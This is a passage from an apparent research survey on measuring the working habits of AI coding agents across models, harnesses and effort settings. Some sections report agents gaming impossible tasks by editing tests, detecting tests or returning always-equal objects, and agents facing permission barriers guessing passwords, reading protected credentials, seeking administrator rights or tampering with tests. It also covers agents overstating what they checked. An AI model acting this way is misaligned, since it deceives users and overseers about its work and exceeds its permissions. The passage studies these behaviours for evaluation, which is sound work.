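For their main test, Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of stacks that used the same harness with different models and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. The typical gap was 0.4 points. For each pair, they estimated the difference in each measure on many random resamples of the tasks. They counted the pair as differing on a measure if the middle 95% of these estimates excluded zero.

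In 58 of the 60 pairs (96.7%), at least three of the six measures differed. The remaining two pairs differed on two.

Such a result needs a baseline, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run and a comparison on six measures has six chances of a false alarm. If the measures were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, about 26% of comparisons between an agent and itself would show a difference on at least one measure. The actual rate can't be calculated this way, because the measures are related. A run with more actions in total will often have more test commands too, so false alarms tend to occur together.

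Badertdinov and Golubev therefore measured it. For each of the 120 members of the pairs, they took four of the five runs of each task, split them randomly into two halves, and compared the halves as if they came from different agents. They did this 100 times for each member.

| Measures that differ | A stack compared with itself | Two stacks with nearly equal solve rates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
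| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.78% | 96.7% |

If the measures had been independent, about 0.2% of self-comparisons would have produced three or more false alarms. The actual rate was more than three times as high, but still far too low to explain the differences between models.

This establishes that the differences are real, but not that they are large, since a small difference can be statistically clear with enough runs. Two agents with the same solve rate may also have solved different tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev address both points with three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved in all five runs, using the same harness:

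| Project | Actions, Opus 5 | Actions, GPT-5.6 Sol | Test invocations, Opus 5 | Test invocations, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPSA | 62.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| ytmusicapi | 67.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| LSDB | 69.8 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 3.6 |

These tasks were chosen to illustrate contrasts, so the gaps aren't typical. But the same pattern holds over 110 tasks, where Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8.

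GPT-5.6 Sol took a quarter as many actions as Opus 5, but that doesn't mean it did a quarter of the work, because actions vary in size. On the ytmusicapi task, GPT-5.6 Sol printed 800 lines of a file with one command, while Opus 5 limited a search to 20 results. GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed its own changes about as often as Opus 5 did. The number of actions is a much better guide to how many steps a user has to follow in the log than to how much code the agent has seen.

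### Recognising a stack by its profile

A profile would be of little use if it changed completely from one project to the next. To test for this, Badertdinov and Golubev split the 413 Python projects in half and profiled each of 111 stacks on both halves. For each profile from one half, they then looked for the most similar profile from the other.

These profiles had eight entries. Four described how much the agent explored, read, wrote and tested. The others were the variety of its actions, how often it switched from one kind of action to another, whether it reviewed its changes after the last edit, and whether it stopped without a passing test after that edit. Badertdinov and Golubev left out solve rates, token counts, total actions and tool names. They measured the similarity of two profiles $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

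$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The most similar profile belonged to the right stack in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% for a random guess. The right stack was among the three most similar profiles in 96.8% of cases. Differences between harnesses don't explain this, because the success rate was 85.5% among the 107 stacks that used the same harness.

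However, the match between the two halves of a stack's profile could come partly from its tasks, because the stacks had not all attempted the same mix. If one stack had mostly attempted tasks that need a lot of searching, both halves of its profile would show a lot of searching, whatever its own habits.

A smaller test largely avoids this problem. Sixteen stacks attempted the same 111 tasks in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript. Badertdinov and Golubev subtracted the average for each task, built profiles from three of the languages and matched them with profiles from the other two. They identified the right stack in 90.3% of cases, compared with 6.25% for random guessing, but the rate was only 56% for the worst split of the languages. Habits therefore seem to carry over to new code, although both tests stay within one benchmark, and an agent that recognises a benchmark may work differently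 for a real user.

### The effect of the harness

The harness has an obvious effect on which tools an agent uses:

| Model and harness | Edits with the harness's own tool | Edits through Python scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, generic harness | 37.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, generic harness | 0.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30.9% | 54.6% |

GPT-5.5 still preferred editing files with scripts after the harness changed, though less strongly. Most users won't care how an agent edits a file as long as the edit is right. They will care more if the harness changes how much the agent checks its work.

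The harness can also change how an agent works. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on SWE-bench Verified with and without a planning tool. The model uses the tool to write a plan and update it as it works, and the harness shows it the current version at every turn. With planning on, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the largest Nemotron 3 model took about a quarter fewer turns, and most of the turns they dropped were checks after the edit. Their costs fell by about 30%, while their solve rates fell by only 0.4 and 2.0 points.

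The planning tool had the opposite effect on the smallest Nemotron 3 model. It cut the share of runs that ended without any edits from 69% to 28%, almost quadrupled the number of turns, and raised the solve rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. Because the same tool made this model work much longer and others stop sooner, no fixed correction for the harness could turn the profile of a stack into a profile of its model.

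*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that some habits depended on the harness, whichever model was running. In OpenCode, both models averaged about two turns per task in which they neither changed a file nor gave a new command, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 in Goose. In OpenHands, six of one model's failures and eight of the other's came from accepting a plausible but wrong solution, which never happened in the other two harnesses. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by no more than 8 points. The counts are small, and some differences come from the limits on each run. Goose and OpenHands stopped a run after 40 turns, but OpenCode had only a time limit.

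Many studies can't separate the model's influence on behaviour from the harness's because they change both at once. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) criticises an earlier comparison for this, since it ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one harness and DeepSeek-V3 in another. It also points out that short runs may reflect either a good search method or a harness that cuts runs off early.

### The effect of reasoning effort

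The effort setting can change a profile as much as a new model does. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on 110 tasks at several settings, with two runs per task:

| Average per run | Low | Medium | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 31.3 | 35.5 | 54.4 |
| Exploring and reading | 14.4 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Changing files | 5.4 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Test invocations | 4.7 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
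| Unproductive tail | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Runs with a review of changes after the last edit | 12.7% | 24.1% | 66.8% |

More than half of the additional actions at the highest effort setting were exploring and reading. The agent also became five times as likely to review its changes at the end. But it ran only slightly more tests, and that increase could easily be due to chance. A user who wants more testing would probably do better to ask for it in the instructions than to raise the effort setting.

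GPT-5.5 showed a similar increase in the generic harness, where its action count rose from 24.2 at medium effort to 43.4 at extra high. Someone who compared one model at medium with another at extra high could easily mistake the effect of the effort setting for a difference in working style.

Profiles also go out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 used `sed -n` to print selected lines in 7% of its file reads. Opus 4.7 did so in 59%, and the figure has stayed near that level since. A team that relies on a profile should measure it again whenever the model, the harness or the setting changes.

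### JetBrains' profiles

Counting actions can't answer every question about an agent's style. Opening a file twice may be wasteful, or it may be necessary because the agent has just changed a related file. A patch that touches five files may be sprawling or may be what the task requires. In August 2026, JetBrains published a method that adds model judges to the counts. Plantenberg and Damonte describe it in *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles*.

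The method first computes facts from the logs and code, such as cost, running time, files changed, repeated reads and commands retried without changes. The judges then receive the issue, the patch, the trajectory and some of the surrounding code. They assess whether the agent found the relevant code, reproduced the bug, identified its cause, fixed that cause, added unnecessary complexity and checked the result.

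Plantenberg and Damonte first compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Junie, JetBrains' coding agent, on 523 tasks. Opus solved 267 and Gemini 254, a gap small enough to be chance. Both solved 214 of the same tasks and both failed 216. They then added GPT-5.5 and a smaller Qwen model. The table combines the two comparisons, so the figures for Gemini cover all 523 tasks, and those for Opus and GPT-5.5 cover the 522 that all four models attempted:

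| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate | 51.1% | 51.5% | 48.6% |
| Runs that ended without the agent running any check | 23.6% | 0% | Fewer than Opus |
| Runs with moderate or severe hallucination | 24.7% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| Patches with significant or severe redundancy | 6.3% | 13.2% | 15.3% |

"Hallucination" here means relying on things the agent hasn't verified, such as a function, file path or package that may not exist. The judges assessed hallucination and redundancy, so those two rows depend on how accurate the judges are.

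Claude Opus 4.7 was good at finding the cause of an unclear bug, and it wrote the cleanest patches. It was weaker at finishing the fix. In some runs it found the right cause but missed a second place that needed the same change, or stopped after writing a test that reproduced the bug. In almost a quarter of its runs, it also did no executable checks of any kind.

GPT-5.5 ran an executable check in every run. It cost within a cent of Opus per run and solved almost the same share of tasks, so a leaderboard would show almost no difference between them. But twice as many of GPT-5.5's patches as Opus's contained significant redundancy, which a reviewer would have to notice and remove.

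Gemini 3.5 Flash made good use of feedback from running code, especially when the task stated the expected behaviour clearly. But it often kept searching after it had found the relevant code, repeated equivalent commands or changed more than the issue asked for. On one private benchmark, it solved the same number of tasks as Opus. It averaged 271 steps to Opus's 184, but cost $1.24 per run to Opus's $2.79. Someone who cares more about cost than about how the agent works might reasonably prefer Gemini.

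One task that both Opus and Gemini solved shows the difference in detail. Both opened a relevant file at step 15. Opus searched within the file, began its fix 13 steps later and finished at step 53. Gemini read the file more broadly, made its first edit to the program itself at step 88 and finished at step 192. Both changed the same file and functions as the reference patch, but Gemini also edited four other files and made an unrequested change. Plantenberg and Damonte present this single example only as an illustration.

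The method also separates different kinds of failure. On more than 85% of the 216 tasks that both models failed, the judges thought each model had at least partly identified the cause. In one case, a program crashed because a text exceeded a length limit. Both agents recognised this but cut the text off instead of splitting it into pieces. A user could correct that mistake with one sentence of feedback, but the same feedback would not help an agent that had never found the right part of the code.

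Plantenberg and Damonte warn that the profiles describe how these models behave in Junie, not in general. They also treat the judges' assessments as clues rather than facts. The judges rely heavily on one reference patch, so they may mark down a valid solution that takes a different approach. This could also affect the comparison between models if one tends to solve problems more like the human contributors did.

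### Other ways to describe a trajectory

Badertdinov and Golubev chose their ten categories in advance. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) finds categories automatically, using a method that language models use to divide text into tokens. The method repeatedly merges actions that often occur together, so an edit followed by a test might become a single unit. A classifier using the resulting patterns identified the agent behind a trajectory with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 11.1% by chance.

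Oderinwale also measured how far apart two agents' mixes of actions are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the shares of each kind of action, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are. The result is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. It averaged 0.52 between generations of the same model family and was 0.53 for one model in two harnesses. The harness therefore seems to matter about as much as a new generation, though the harness comparison used an old model, Claude 3.5. A large difference was also almost inevitable, because one of the harnesses, Agentless, follows a nearly fixed 13-step procedure.

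*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) records what became of each action, such as whether an edit survived to the end of the run. It also aligns two runs of the same task to find where they diverge, and defines warning signs with exact thresholds. A "search loop", for instance, is at least ten searches or reads in a row without an edit or a test.

Some of their warning signs depended heavily on the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 solved similar shares of 266 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, but it worked differently in each. It made at least five edits without first using a planning tool in 49.6% of Claude Code runs and 0.4% of OpenCode runs. It read the same file three times in quick succession in 16.9% of Claude Code runs and 43.6% of OpenCode runs. An evaluator who had seen only one harness might have attributed these behaviours to the model.

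Broad categories are easier to apply consistently than specific ones. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to label an agent's stated thoughts as well as its actions, using 10 broad categories, 46 narrower ones and 120 very specific ones. When two people labelled the same 90 passages, they agreed on 86% of the broad labels, 48% of the narrower ones and 30% of the most specific. A profile built from the broad labels was fairly stable from one sample of runs to another. The specific labels can help show what to look for in a single run, but comparisons between agents shouldn't depend on them.

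### Whether a profile is only a fingerprint

Even if all these results are correct, they could be unimportant, because a profile might identify an agent without showing whether its work is good. Some of the most consistent habits are trivial. Claude Opus 5 used the option that shortens test output in 99.8% of its test commands, which is distinctive but makes no difference to the quality of its patches.

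Identifying a model doesn't take much evidence, either. *Who Is Behind the Harness* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identified 24 models from their behaviour on three small coding tasks, each in two versions. The aim was to detect providers that secretly substitute one model for another. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 99% depending on the harness, and each harness needed its own reference data. This helps catch dishonest providers, but it doesn't help anyone choose a model for a job. The same is true of Badertdinov and Golubev's 85.1%, and they describe their profiles as low-level signatures rather than evidence about how agents solve problems.

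The objection is therefore right that identifying agents accurately is no evidence that the measured habits matter. But many of those habits do matter, because they make more work for the user whether or not they affect the solve rate. If an agent edits four files that nobody asked it to touch, a reviewer has to read those edits even if they are harmless. If it never runs its code, the user has to run it.

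A behaviour that helps identify an agent can also matter to its user. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the user specifies how a function should behave, but one of the supplied tests contradicts the specification. The user asks the agent to follow the specification in such cases and forbids changes to the tests. The recorded behaviour includes whether the agent follows these instructions or alters the test. Of the three tasks, this one contributed most to identifying the models, although part of its contribution may come from how the agents worded their explanations.

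A profile alone can't show whether a habit leads to better patches. Plantenberg and Damonte's counts for Opus imply that it solved 55% of the tasks on which it ran no check and 50% of the others. Opus may have skipped the checks when the fix was easy, so this difference doesn't show that checking does harm. As Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) explain in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, a fair comparison of successful and failed runs has to account for both the agent and the difficulty of the task.

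## Thoroughness and persistence

A user might call an agent thorough because it reads the surrounding code before it changes anything, and persistent because it keeps going after a test fails. Both habits can also be wasteful. An agent can spend 50 steps checking a patch that was already right, or keep trying to write to a locked folder until its budget runs out. To measure these habits, an evaluator has to tie each one to events in the trajectory, and then find out whether more of it helps.

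### Which events to count

Thoroughness covers at least four habits:

| Habit | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before editing | Steps taken, or files read, before the first edit | A lost agent also reads a lot |
| Reproducing the fault | Whether the agent made the error appear before it edited anything | The script may fail for some other reason |
| Checking the final version | Whether a test ran after the last edit | The test may not touch the changed code |
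| Finding companion places | Share of the places needing the change that the agent changed | Someone has to know where those places are |

The timing in the third row is easy to get wrong. An agent that runs the tests five times and then makes one more edit submits a final version it hasn't tested.

For companion places, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, use the reference patch as the list. If $H^*$ is the set of functions that the reference patch changes, and $H$ is the set that the agent's patch changes, then

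$$\text{edit recall} = \frac{|H^* \cap H|}{|H^*|}, \qquad \text{edit precision} = \frac{|H^* \cap H|}{|H|}$$

Suppose the reference patch changes four functions, and the agent changes three of those and two others. Its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. Low recall suggests that the agent missed code it needed to change, while low precision suggests that it changed code it didn't need to. But the measure is rather coarse. In the matplotlib bug, one function handles both `sharex` and `sharey`, so an agent that fixed only `sharey` would get full recall. An agent that made a valid fix in a different function would get zero recall.

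To measure persistence, an evaluator needs to record each action and its result, because runs of similar length can differ in what the agent did and whether it worked. Mehtiyev and Assunção's parser in *Beyond Resolution Rates* therefore labels clean edits separately from edits that cause syntax errors, and passing tests separately from failing ones. On one Django task, two agents took 37 and 36 actions. Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times, while GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

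With such labels, an evaluator can count the steps after the first failed test or the commands that an agent repeats word for word. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also calculates a recovery rate, the share of errors that the agent follows with an error-free step within three turns.

Changes of approach are harder to count, because an agent can keep editing its code while pursuing the same idea. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, describe a bug in SymPy that made it divide polynomials incorrectly. An agent called Prometheus decided that the problem was in how the program handled symbols. Its fix caused recursion errors, which it tried to repair by adding more code over several rounds, without reconsidering its first idea. Counting its distinct edits would have overstated how many approaches it tried.

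### Why long runs look like failures

Majgaonkar and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that the failed runs were longer in every case, by 12.6% to 82.5%. They suggest that stopping long runs early could save computation on attempts that would fail anyway.

The trouble is that hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. Here is an invented example in which one agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each:

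| | Successful runs | Their average steps | Failed runs | Their average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 8 | 20 | 2 | 15 |
| Hard task | 2 | 70 | 8 | 60 |
| Both together | 10 | 30 | 10 | 51 |

In the bottom row, failed runs are 70% longer than successful ones, even though successful runs are longer on each task. Pooling the tasks reverses the relation because most of the failures come from the hard task, where every run is long (an example of Simpson's paradox). Stopping every run at 50 steps would save some money on this agent, but would eliminate both of its successes on the hard task.

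Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same reversal in real data. They collected 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that had attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. When they compared each agent's successes with its failures across all tasks, the failures were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. Then, for each task, they compared the agents that had solved it with those that hadn't. This was possible for 416 tasks, since no agent solved 55 of the others and every agent solved the remaining 29. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%). They averaged 44.0 steps, and the failed ones 39.6.

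The second comparison is also flawed, because it compares different agents. Stronger agents may take more steps whatever the task, in which case forcing a weak agent to work longer wouldn't help it. Each agent ran only once per task, so the data can't separate this explanation from the possibility that working longer improves results.

Comparing repeated runs of the same task is a better way to test whether run length reflects how well an agent is working. CoderForge-Preview is a public collection of 413,278 agent trajectories, and one part of it has 3,381 tasks with both successful and failed runs. If you pair a failed run with a successful run of a different task, the failed run has more shell commands in about 70% of pairs. When both runs are of the same task, this drops to 53%, which is close to chance. So run length seems to depend much more on the task than on the quality of the agent's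 work.

### What successful agents do

Mehtiyev and Assunção also looked at how the 19 agents spent their steps. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Habit | Correlation with solve rate |
|---|---|
| Waiting longer before the first edit | +0.68 |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on edits | −0.78 |
| Spending more of the run on validation | +0.50 |

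The one exception is the Trae harness with the Doubao model, which solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. Mehtiyev and Assunção think the model can write correct patches without testing them, but the parser may also have failed to recognise its tests.

These correlations compare different agents, and better models tend to have other strengths besides better habits, so the correlations don't show that a given agent would solve more tasks if it read more first. The runs in CoderForge-Preview give some reason to doubt that it would. When a successful and a failed run of the same task differed in whether the agent opened a file before editing it, the successful run was the one that did so in 48% of pairs. Early testing was slightly better at predicting success, at about 57%. The clearest warning sign was editing three or more files in the first 30% of the run,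 which identified the failed run in 64% of pairs, but even that would be a poor reason to stop a particular run.

These habits seem to depend much more on the agent than on the task. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the habits of six agents barely changed with the size of the reference patch. Claude 3 Opus started editing at once on both small and large patches, while Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness waited until about the tenth step. Strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation and weak ones 12–19%, regardless of patch size. This consistency makes such habits suitable for a behavioural profile.

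But patch size is a poor measure of difficulty, as the same paper shows. All 19 agents failed 12 tasks whose reference patches change ten lines or fewer. In one of these, matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for certain Mac screens and then saves the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again every time someone saves and reloads the figure. The reference patch corrects the saved value in three lines. The best agent worked for 61 steps, found the right file and understood the doubling, but then edited four other files to prevent the doubling itself. It would have done well on most measures of thoroughness. The flat lines therefore show that agents don't adjust to patch size, but agents may still adjust to difficulty. All 19 took more steps on harder tasks, though they were probably stuck for some of those extra steps.

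### Habits that mean different things in different harnesses

Ma and colleagues checked whether rules of this kind hold across many agents. They took seven patterns from earlier research and tested them on 64,380 runs by 126 combinations of model and harness, with 43 harnesses in all. For each combination, they calculated whether runs with the pattern succeeded more or less often than runs without it:

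| Pattern | Combinations where it goes with success | Combinations where it goes with failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run shorter than the median | 93 | 8 |
| Longest streak of errors shorter than the median | 86 | 13 |
| Exploring before the first edit | 26 | 12 |
| Exploration makes up 30–50% of actions | 60 | 34 |
| Testing after an edit | 50 | 33 |
| Less varied actions late in the run | 45 | 46 |
| Getting out of the first streak of errors within two turns | 44 | 54 |

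Short runs and short streaks of errors are nearly always associated with success. Exploring first usually is too, but Ma and colleagues could calculate this association for only 40 combinations, because in many of the others almost every run explores first, leaving nothing to compare. The last three patterns are associated with success in some combinations and failure in others. The size of the effect varies across combinations for all seven patterns.

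Task difficulty alone would produce the two most consistent patterns. Ma and colleagues compare each combination's runs across all its tasks, as Mehtiyev and Assunção do in their first comparison, and hard tasks lead to longer runs and longer streaks of errors. So the trap described above probably accounts for all 93 cases on the larger side of the 93 to 8 result.

Difficulty may also explain some of the reversals. If an agent tests every patch, testing can't distinguish its good runs from its bad ones. If it tests only when unsure, its tested patches will fail more often than its untested ones, even if each test helps. Chance also contributes, because a pattern with no effect anywhere would appear to help in about half the combinations and hurt in the rest. But for all seven patterns, the results vary more between combinations than chance alone would produce.

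Ma and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over run length to the harness, which statistically explains 64% of it, compared with 10% for the model family. The 64% overstates the harness's role, because with 43 harnesses to fit, even randomly shuffled labels explain about a third of the variation in measures like this one. Still, evaluators who want to reward testing after edits should first check that such testing is associated with success in the harness they are using, on tasks of similar difficulty.

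### Lucky passes

An agent can also solve a task by a method that nobody would want to see again. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, call this a *lucky pass*. They ran eight models in OpenHands on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and kept the 47 tasks with at least five successful runs. For each task, they merged successful runs into a map of known ways to solve it, with branches where the runs had gone about it differently. They then compared each remaining run with the map and gave it a score out of 100:

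$$q = 25C + 25H + 18G + 12W + 10A + 10P$$

Each letter stands for a number from 0 to 1. $C$ is the share of the closest known route that the run covers, and $H$ measures how orderly the run is, with deductions for going backwards and for blind retries. $G$ is the share of the expected stages (such as exploring, editing and checking) that the run includes, $W$ measures how closely the order of those stages matches, and $A$ measures how closely the individual actions match. $P$ is 1 if the patch passes. A passing run that scores below 47 is a lucky pass.

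Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) were lucky. Sahoo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

| Kind of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests failed to catch | 41 |
| Short run without any checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Very long, unfocused search | 5 |

The share of passes that were lucky differs a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 87.9% of its runs, and 0.5% of those passes were lucky. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3%, and 18.7% of those passes were lucky, many of them short runs without any checking. GPT-4.1 had the highest share of lucky passes, at 23.2%. Each instance of blind retrying wasted an average of 11.4 steps in lucky runs, compared with 2.7 in the best runs.

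The term "lucky" is too broad. It includes valid but unusual solutions, which aren't lucky, and partial fixes that pass, which are mainly a fault in the tests. Without those two groups, 66 runs remain, or about 6% of the passes. The formula also favours conventional behaviour, because 65 of the 90 points that don't depend on the result reward similarity to other runs. An agent with an original and efficient method could lose most of those points. Calling a pass "lucky" also suggests that the agent would often fail on a second attempt, but only repeated runs can establish that.

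### Working on after the patch is right

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long agents continue after they have solved the task. They saved the state of the code after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. If the first passing version appears at step $F$ and the agent stops at step $S$, then

$$\text{termination lag} = S - F, \qquad \text{share of the run after the fix} = \frac{S-F}{S}$$

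An agent that first has a correct patch at step 10 and stops at step 25 has a lag of 15 steps, or 60% of its run. The medians for successful runs in OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Model | Termination lag in steps | Share of the run after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |

Some of this work is justified, because the agent can't see the hidden tests and so doesn't know that it has finished. In the settings that Cim and colleagues broke down by activity, 48–63% of the later steps went on verification, which a thorough agent should do. Some of the other steps may improve the patch in ways that a maintainer would notice but the tests don't measure. The lag is best understood as the most that an agent could save if it knew exactly when to stop.

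Continuing to work also carries a small risk. In 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. The figure for GPT-6 Luna was 4%.

Kim and colleagues analysed 16,758 trajectories and found that when the more capable models failed, they had usually edited the right part of the code but written the wrong change. In SWE-agent and OpenHands, 60–69% of these models' failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified changed at least half of the functions in the reference patch.

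They then sorted 914 such failures from SWE-agent, including those of weaker models. In 39.7% of them, by their account, the agent reached the correct code and then overwrote it or kept changing it back and forth. The largest part of this group is 266 runs in which the agent edited the right file at least three times and kept none of those edits. The edits may all have been wrong, in which case the agent lost nothing by discarding them. The evidence is stronger for another 97 runs, where an earlier edit shared more than half of its text with the reference patch. In five of these, the agent had written the reference patch exactly but did not keep it. Kim and colleagues resubmitted those five versions, and all passed. A harness could save each version as the agent works, but it would still need a way to pick the right one without seeing the hidden tests.

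### Persistence, stubbornness and bending the rules

Whether an agent is stubborn to continue depends on the evidence available to it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people mark three points in 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks: the mistake that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive mistake came at step 7, the median point of no recovery at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16. An agent that continues before any sign appears isn't stubborn, though it may not have checked its work early enough.

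An agent's persistence is easier to judge on impossible tasks, because the right behaviour is to stop and say so. *ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), makes ordinary tasks impossible by changing their tests. One version changes a single expected result so that it contradicts the task description, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, for example, one test requires an error message to name the missing attribute, and the next requires it to name a different attribute. The agent is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests are wrong, so the ideal pass rate is 0%.

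GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered expected result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some passes on the altered tasks may be misunderstandings, because an altered result can look like the intended behaviour if the bug report is vague. Misunderstanding can't explain passing contradictory tests. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test, counted how often the test had called it, or returned an object that compares as equal to everything.

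When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a human and end the run, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate changed much less. So at least the two OpenAI models broke the rules partly because they had no accepted way to give up. All of these models date from 2025.

There are other ways to make a task impossible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) takes away the tools that every successful run had used, although an agent might still find a method that no earlier run had tried. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studies agents that set up software projects, including some they cannot set up. An agent that reports success on one of those must have taken a shortcut.

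A pass rate of 0% doesn't prove good judgement, however. An agent that struggles honestly for 80 steps gets the same perfect score as one that sees the contradiction and stops, and so does an agent that gives up at the first error on every task. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, built a benchmark that can tell these agents apart. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and put 12 kinds of obstacle in the way, which call for different responses:

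| Obstacle | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier | The agent may not write to the source folder | Stop and ask for help |
| Blocked testing | The agent can't read the test files | Finish the fix and say that it is untested |
| Temporary fault | A command fails once | Try again |
| No bug | The code already works | Check, and report this |

For each lasting obstacle, Chen and colleagues defined in advance what an agent must have seen to know that it is stuck. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a text-processing library in a read-only folder. By step 5, its edit had failed, it had seen that the administrator owned the folder, and it had been unable to change the permissions, which was enough to know that it was stuck. The agent went on to retry the edit, try to gain administrator rights and disable the failing test, until it had used all 80 steps.

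If an agent has enough evidence at step $t^*$ of a budget of $B$ steps, and then makes $n$ more tool calls, its persistence beyond that point is

$$\frac{n}{B - t^*}$$

With 80 steps, enough evidence at step 8 and 36 more calls, an agent has used half of what was left.

Across eight models, agents facing a lasting barrier gathered enough evidence of it in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 38.9 calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used up the whole budget. The agents could instead have ended the run and marked the result as unverified.

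In some runs, agents went beyond persistence and broke rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash guessed passwords, tried to read protected credentials or tampered with tests in 18.0% of its runs against lasting barriers. The next highest rate was 4.2%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents usually had enough evidence to stop within the first tenth of the budget, so Chen and colleagues' finding that every rule-breaking action came after that point is less informative than it sounds.

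As in *ImpossibleBench*, a formal way to ask for help made a big difference. When models had a tool for handing the task to a human, and instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol never used up the budget even without the tool, and with it they stopped within a few calls of having enough evidence.

The tool also made some agents give up too soon. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over an empty patch because of a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on tasks it could still complete fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A test with only impossible tasks would not have shown this drop.

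Qwen3-Coder 30B had the opposite problem and rarely used the tool. Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness that detected telltale combinations of errors and reminded the model to consider what it could still do. On a separate set of tasks, the share of lasting barriers the model reported rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script removed the obstacle after each report, and the share of tasks the model went on to solve rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Its solve rate on tasks without obstacles hardly changed.

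## Overconfidence in an agent's claims about its work

When an agent stops, the user has to decide how much of its work to check, often with only its closing message to go on. That message can be too optimistic in several ways. An agent that has tried to fix matplotlib's `sharey` bug might put the chance that its patch works at 95%, although patches it rates that highly work only half the time. It might write that all the tests pass when it ran only one of them. Or it might describe the fix correctly but leave out that most of the tests never ran because a package failed to install.

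Evaluators measure each of these faults differently. They test stated probabilities by comparing many of them with the results. They can check a claim about the work against the trajectory. Omissions are harder to measure because there is no claim to check, so evaluators usually plant an obstacle and see whether the agent mentions it. This also catches an agent that only ever writes "Done" and so makes no false claims about its testing.

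### How to score a stated probability

Let $c_i$ be the agent's stated probability of solving task $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it didn't. The simplest measure of overconfidence is the average of the $c_i$ minus the solve rate. But an agent that is overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others can score zero, so evaluators also use three other measures.

The *expected calibration error* sorts the predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar size, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. It compares the average prediction in each group with the share of tasks solved, and weights the gaps by the number of tasks:

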